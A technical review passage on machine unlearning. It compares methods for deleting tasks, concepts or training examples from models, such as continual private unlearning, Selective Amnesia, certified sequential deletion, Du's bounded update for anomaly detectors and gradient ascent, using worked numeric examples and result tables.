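Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, object that a deliberately bad prediction can reveal a deletion. If a robot's other skills should make it reasonably good at a task, random behaviour suggests that it once learned the task and had to forget it. In their example, a patient teaches a household robot to help with a medical treatment and later wants no trace of this to remain when a friend visits.

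Under this approach, deleting a task must leave the weights with the same distribution as if the system had been retrained on only the remaining tasks, in the same order. The user therefore says in advance whether each task is permanent or temporary. The main network learns the permanent tasks and rehearses stored examples of them, while a separate copy of the main network learns each temporary task. To delete a temporary task, the operator discards its copy and stored examples. If the user decides to keep the task instead, the main network learns to imitate the copy, and the task can no longer be deleted this way.

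Liu and colleagues compared five networks that had learned and then deleted tasks with five retrained networks that had never learned those tasks. They first measured how much the retrained networks' outputs differed from one another because of their random seeds. On CIFAR-100, 96% of the differences between unlearned and retrained networks fell within that range for their method, compared with none for *Learning with Selective Forgetting*. Their method's average accuracy on the remaining tasks was 63.9%, compared with 66.7% for the best ordinary continual-learning method. The test can be lenient when the retrained networks already differ a lot from one another. For this reason, plain EWC scored 76% on CIFAR-10, even though it is designed to retain tasks.

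The guarantee comes from separating the networks, and it holds only if no other network trains on a temporary task's examples. The published pseudocode breaks this rule by having the main network rehearse stored examples of every task that hasn't been deleted yet, including temporary ones, so discarding a temporary network would leave traces of its task in the main one. This is probably a mistake, since the text elsewhere describes rehearsing only fully remembered tasks, but a program that followed the pseudocode exactly would lose the guarantee.

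The method isolates the data instead of removing its influence from shared weights. This makes deletion instant and exact, but requires storing a full extra network for every temporary task. For a model with a billion weights and 100 temporary tasks, that is another 100 billion weights. The user also has to know beforehand what might need deleting, as in mixed-privacy forgetting, which separates core data from user data.

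### Replacing a concept in an image generator

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, use EWC to make image generators forget a concept, such as a celebrity or nudity, without access to the training data. Their derivation starts close to the retrained model. By Bayes' rule, and up to a constant,

log p(w | D_r) = log p(w | D) − log p(D_f | w)

The left side is the probability of the weights given only the retain set. The first term on the right is the same probability given all the data, which EWC approximates with its penalty. Optimizing the second term makes the forgotten images less probable, which amounts to gradient ascent.

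This worked badly when Heng and Soh tried it on a small generator of handwritten digits, which they trained to forget the digit 0. The generator kept drawing zeros, and its other digits got worse even though training also rehearsed them. One difficulty is that such models can compute only a lower bound on the log-probability of an image. Training might, for example, lower the bound from −10 to −50 while the true value stays at −5.

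Heng and Soh therefore replace the gradient ascent with ordinary training on substitute images. The final method maximises

E_sub[log p(x | c_f)] − (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)² + E_keep[log p(x | c_r)]

The first term trains the generator to produce substitutes for the unwanted concept, c_f, which can be random noise or pictures of something else. The last term retrains it on the concepts to keep, c_r, using images it generated before the update. When the substitute was noise, the digit generator stopped drawing zeros but still drew the other digits. The operator has to store the old weights, their Fisher information and the generated images, but no training data.

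The substitution also changes the goal. A generator that had never seen a certain actor would probably draw some other person when given his name, not noise. Noise would reveal that someone had deleted him, which is the Streisand effect again. A plausible substitute face would be less conspicuous, but Heng and Soh test for forgetting by checking whether a classifier still recognises the concept in the generated images. This test can't show how much information about the actor remains in the weights because it measures only the outputs.

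The EWC penalty may even protect some of that information, because Heng and Soh compute the Fisher information over all concepts, including the unwanted one, as their use of Bayes' rule requires. Fisher forgetting computes it without the forget set.

### Certified deletion while training continues

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) present the strongest recent theory in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*. They extend certified removal to a model that learns tasks one after another and may have to delete any of them. At every point, the published model must be nearly indistinguishable from one that learned only the remaining tasks, with the same kind of noise added to both. A uniform penalty keeps the learner's weights close to their previous values.

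This penalty determines how quickly the influence of a deleted task fades. Suppose a model has one weight and every task's loss has curvature μ. Compare a model that learned a certain task with one that skipped it. Each later task multiplies the difference between them by

ρ = λ / (μ + λ)

If λ equals μ, ρ is 0.5, and only 0.1% of the difference remains after ten more tasks. If λ is nine times μ, ρ is 0.9 and 35% remains. The stronger penalty helps the model keep old skills, but it also preserves the data that somebody wants deleted. Hu and colleagues show that the best λ for learning can be very different from the best one for unlearning.

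The simplest method relies on a task's influence fading over time, and adds enough noise to hide the remaining difference from a model retrained without that task. It needs almost no extra storage but can require a lot of noise for a recent task, whose influence has had little time to fade. Another method uses Hessians to estimate the retrained model's weights. It harms performance less but requires more storage, and a hybrid of the two methods reduces the storage needed.

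These guarantees hold for non-convex models, but they depend on bounds that may be loose for a deep network. If the loss curves downwards, μ is negative and ρ is greater than 1, so the difference can grow with every task. With μ = −0.1 and λ = 1, the difference could nearly triple over ten tasks.

The guarantee also covers only the published model. In the simplest method, the operator publishes a copy with added noise and continues training the original, which keeps any influence of the deleted task that has not faded. The guarantee therefore does not protect against someone who steals the original.

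### A stream of deletion requests

Other work from 2026 deals with repeated requests but often sets an easier goal. *ICCU* (2026) puts refusal rules in a language model's context to stop it from giving out unwanted information, but the information stays in the weights. The paper also sets a useful requirement for any method, that the final behaviour should not depend on the order of the requests and that a new request should not undo an earlier one.

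*Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) also tries to prevent such reversals, by making sure the classifier never again gives forgotten images their original labels. For individual images, this goes further than retraining without them would, since a retrained network usually still labels most of them correctly.

Some methods do aim to match a model retrained without the deleted data. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) deletes single examples from image generators one after another. The operator discards each example after processing the request, and the final generator should behave like one retrained without any of them. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a language model forgets 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80. After each round, its answers about the forgotten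 authors overlapped with the reference answers roughly as much as a retrained model's did. This is encouraging because small errors can build up over several rounds, but the test only measures outputs and doesn't rule out traces in the weights.

Certifying a series of deletions is also difficult because people may decide what to delete after seeing the model. Someone might ask an image generator for a picture of herself, recognise one of her photographs in the result, and then request its deletion. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) excludes such cases by assuming that requests are independent of the released models. It also assumes the operator can keep all the remaining data, which many lifelong learners can't do. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) drops the independence assumption and studies requesters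 who know the training set and see every earlier version of the model before choosing the next example to delete.

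## The two methods given the same request

In their survey of machine unlearning, Liu and colleagues define unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. They list Du's method as an application and describe it as eliminating harmful samples, including false negatives and false positives, from the model. But a false negative may never have been in the training data, and Du's method trains the detector on false positives instead of eliminating them.

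Du and colleagues distinguish their method from Cao and Yang's, which they describe as "unlearning of the data previously used for training, instead of unlearning a testing sample". A testing sample is an event that the detector receives after training. They use the word "unlearning" because, for a detector that models only normal events, remembering that an event is abnormal amounts to forgetting that it is normal.

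### Deleting a number from the training data

The one-weight model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 can receive the same request under both methods. Its loss on a number x is (w − x)²/2, and training ended at w = 4. Retraining without the 10 gives 2, as does the Newton step. Suppose an operator instead uses Du's update, leaving out the penalty on weight changes. Each step moves the weight away from 10, until the loss on the 10 reaches the bound:

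| Model | Weight | Loss on 10 | Total loss on 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 18 | 7 |
| Du's update, bound 24.5 | about 3 | 24.5 | 2.5 |
| Retrained | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Du's update, bound 50 | about 0 | 50 | 7 |

A bound of 32 would give the right weight, but 32 is the retrained model's loss on the 10, so the operator would have to retrain to find it. Du and colleagues base the bound on the alarm threshold, which reflects how sensitive the detector should be rather than what the model learned from the 10.

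Their usual bound, twice the threshold, always overshoots in this example. The original model accepts the 10 only if the threshold is above 18, so the bound is above 36 and the weight ends below about 1.5. With a threshold of 25, the weight ends near 0, as far from the retrained weight as the original was. The update still corrects the detector, which now flags the 10 and continues to accept the other numbers, where its loss is at most 4.5.

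The update also doesn't depend on how much the 10 affected training. Suppose the model had trained on 100 numbers that averaged 4, including one 10. Retraining without the 10 would give 3.94, but Du's update with a bound of 24.5 would still end near 3, because it uses only the current weight and the 10.

The final weight can reveal the deleted number. Someone who knows that the bound was 24.5 can work out that the weight stopped about 7 away from the number. If the weight is 3, the number must have been close to 10 or −4. The retrained weight is 2 whatever the deleted number was. Du's update therefore fails Definition 1 in this example.

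Exactly reversing the training steps that used the deleted data doesn't reproduce retraining without it. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) record the weight changes from each training batch and later subtract those from batches that contained the deleted data. They acknowledge that the result differs from retraining because every later step depended on the earlier ones. For example, a model that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each training value goes to 5 after training on 10, then to 3.5 after training on 2. Subtracting the first change gives −1.5, while training on the 2 alone gives 1. Gradient ascent is a cruder reversal because it uses gradients at the final weights instead of the ones from training.

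### Correcting a verdict on a number the model never saw

Now suppose the model trained only on 1, 2 and 3, so its weight is 2. A 10 arrives later, and its loss of 32 is below the threshold of 40, so the detector accepts it. An expert then reports a false negative.

The current model was never trained on the 10, so if the aim were a model trained without it, the operator should do nothing. The forget set is empty, and a Newton step on the retain set has length zero. But doing nothing doesn't fix the error. Du's update with a bound of 50 moves the weight to about 0, where the detector flags the 10 and still accepts the other three numbers.

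This update adds information about the 10 to the model. The weight didn't previously depend on the 10, but now anyone who knows the bound and the earlier weight can calculate that number from the new weight. Du's method also stores the event in the memory set, which makes sense for an attack the detector should remember, but someone who requests deletion wants the opposite.

The two goals can overlap, because Du and colleagues allow for a few unnoticed anomalies in the training data. If the 10 was one of them, retraining without it gives a weight of 2 and a loss of 32 on the 10. The retrained detector then also correctly flags the 10 as an anomaly if the threshold is 25, but still accepts it if the threshold is 40.

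### Gradient ascent as a way to delete data

No published experiment seems to compare the two full methods on the same request. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) includes Fisher forgetting and gradient ascent among its baselines, but its gradient ascent adds the gradients accumulated on the forget set back to the weights, without Du's bound or penalty.

The negative-gradient baseline that Golatkar and colleagues tested in 2019 provides some indirect evidence. They trained the network on the full dataset for ten more epochs but reversed the gradient for the images in the forget set. To keep the loss from diverging, they capped it at chance level, which is ln 10, or about 2.30, for ten classes. These are the results for All-CNN:

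| Forget set | Forget-set error, retrained | Forget-set error, negative gradient | Test error, retrained | Test error, negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Lacuna-10 class | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 100% | 100% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| 100 Lacuna-10 images | 15.3% | 0% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 19.3% | 0% | 14.6% | 13.4% |

The error on the retain set was zero throughout. When the request was to forget a whole class, the baseline matched retraining almost exactly on these measures, but the network relearned the class quickly, which suggests that much of the information was still there. When the request was to forget 100 images, the baseline didn't change the predictions. The ResNet results followed the same pattern.

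A likely reason is that the network was also training on the other images of the same class, about 300 in Lacuna-10 and 4,900 in CIFAR-10, which pulled its predictions back towards the correct label. The cap did not hold the loss down. When the loss on an image is above the cap of 2.30, the correct label has a probability below 10%, so another label must be more probable and the network gets the image wrong. The network made no errors, so its loss on each of the 100 images must have ended at or below the cap.

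Du's full method uses a much lower learning rate than this baseline, which kept the learning rate from the earlier fine-tuning. It also stops at a bound based on the alarm threshold and uses a weighted penalty instead of training on the whole dataset. It might therefore change the predictions for 100 images, which the baseline failed to do. But it would probably not remove more information, because small steps, early stopping and the penalty all keep the weights close to their original values.

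A method closer to Du's comes from federated learning, where many users train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Forgetting to Witness*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) use the same expression, ReLU(BND − L(x)), to delete users' training data, along with a reduced learning rate and a uniform penalty on weight changes. They also train the model to imitate a deliberately incompetent network on the deleted data. They want the model to behave as if it had never encountered that data, but they try to achieve this by making its predictions on the data random, and a retrained network's predictions usually aren't random. They also treat the bound as a measure of how strongly the user wants to forget. Matching a retrained model, however, requires a particular loss for each example, and exceeding that loss is an error.

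### Why gradient ascent misses the retrained model

If the operator picks the forget set at random, a retrained network should be about as accurate on it as on the test set, since it was trained on neither. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that the chance of the two accuracies differing by at least ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of forgotten examples. For 100 examples, the chance of a gap of 20 percentage points or more is less than 0.1%. Pushing the accuracy on such a set well below the test accuracy therefore makes the network less like a retrained one.

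Combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set doesn't solve this problem. In one of their models, the loss on each example is e^(−w), averaged over the examples, plus a penalty of w²/2. Because every example has the same loss, removing some of them doesn't change the average, and the original and retrained weights are both 0.567. The combined method minimises the retain set's average loss minus the forget set's, plus the penalty. The two averages cancel, leaving only the penalty, which drives the weight to 0. Every step moves the model further from the retrained one, so no stopping rule can help.

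Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10. With most settings, gradient ascent either barely changed the network or badly damaged it. Some runs appeared to forget ten random images without much damage, but finding them meant choosing the learning rate and stopping point after seeing the comparison with the retrained networks. Combining ascent with descent worked better for one forget set, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

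Matching a retrained model can also require learning something new. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a small model whose data contain a shortcut and a more complex pattern. The shortcut predicts the label everywhere, while the pattern predicts it in the retain set and predicts the opposite in the forget set. Over the full dataset, the pattern's two effects cancel, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set relies almost entirely on the pattern, however small the forget set is. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance between shortcut and pattern, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. Fisher forgetting has a related limitation, since adding noise is not a way to learn a missing feature.

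The difference may stay hidden until someone trains the model further. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of CIFAR-100 from small vision transformers, then trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with features from the retrained model, 84.4% after NegGrad+ and 75.5% after unlearning with random labels.

### The methods side by side

| | Scrubbing (Golatkar and colleagues) | Bounded unlearning (Du and colleagues) |
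|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remove the influence of chosen training examples | Make a detector flag an event it wrongly accepted |
| Standard of success | Nobody can distinguish the result from a retrained model after S₀ | The event's loss exceeds the alarm threshold, with few new errors elsewhere |
| Data needed | The retain set, or suitable quantities saved from it | The event, its label and a memory set |
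| Guarantee | Exact for quadratic losses and gradient flow; in the deep-network tests, the bounds were too large to protect against an attacker | None for other events, though the operator can check the loss on the reported one |
| Cost | Estimating the curvature or tuning the noise, plus retraining to compute the bound | About a second per update on the HDFS logs, plus the expert's time |
| Main failure | Noise damages retained knowledge while information may remain | False alarms if the bound or learning rate is too high |

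### Choosing a method for a request

Suppose a cardholder asks her bank, for privacy reasons, to delete her past payments from a fraud detector. A detector retrained without them would probably still accept her payments, while Du's method would make the detector treat them as fraud and then keep them in the memory set. Scrubbing rightly aims to match the retrained detector, but it is safe only for models where the weight shift is accurate and little information about the deleted data remains, such as linear models or networks designed for forgetting.

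For an ordinary deep network, retraining is the better choice if the operator has the resources. There may be enough time, since Graves and colleagues say that the European Union's data protection law gives companies up to a month to remove the data. If the operator can retrain within that month, one run may be able to handle several requests. Retraining also makes more sense for large deletions. Golatkar and colleagues assume a small forget set because retraining would otherwise be preferable. *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (2024), whose experiments removed 10% and 50% of the data, reports that Fisher forgetting tends to damage a model severely when the forget set is large.

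**Mislabeled training data.** A cat picture labeled "chair" is both a training example to remove and the cause of a wrong prediction to correct. Raising the loss on "chair" makes that label less likely but doesn't teach the network that the picture shows a cat. If the correct label is known, training on it is more useful. Chilkuri and Eliasmith (*Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, 2022) swapped the labels of all the 2s and 3s in MNIST, which reduced test accuracy to 78%. They then trained on correctly labeled 2s and 3s, allowing only weight changes that should leave the scores for the other digits roughly unchanged. Accuracy rose to 98%, the same as with clean data from the start. A uniform penalty on weight changes didn't work, consistent with Du and colleagues' results. A zero-positive detector can't use this approach for a missed attack, because there may be no known correct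 event to replace it with.

If nobody knows the correct labels, the operator can still remove the wrong ones. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared five unlearning methods with retraining on accuracy and running time, but not privacy. Gradient ascent was consistently the weakest when the mislabeled images belonged to one of the known classes. Random relabeling did much better. On Food-101N, a large set of food photographs with real labeling errors, it reached 73.1% accuracy in 41 minutes, while retraining reached 74.2% in 422 minutes. Golatkar's relearning tests suggest that random relabeling leaves information behind, but that matters less when the goal is only better predictions.

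Retraining isn't always the best standard for this task. Santana and Cordeiro replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with pictures of other things, each with an arbitrary CIFAR-10 label. The network trained on this mixture reached 95.1% accuracy, but retraining without the added pictures gave only 91.0%, probably because the first network had learned useful visual features from them. A retrained model also inherits any errors that nobody found. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods for removing the effects of corrupted data get worse rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of it.

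Du's method is best for correcting a missed attack, particularly when the detector has to recognise similar attacks immediately. The operator should test each update on normal events that were not used to make it. Retraining is better when normal behaviour has changed so much that the detector would need many small corrections, provided the new training also uses the reported attacks.
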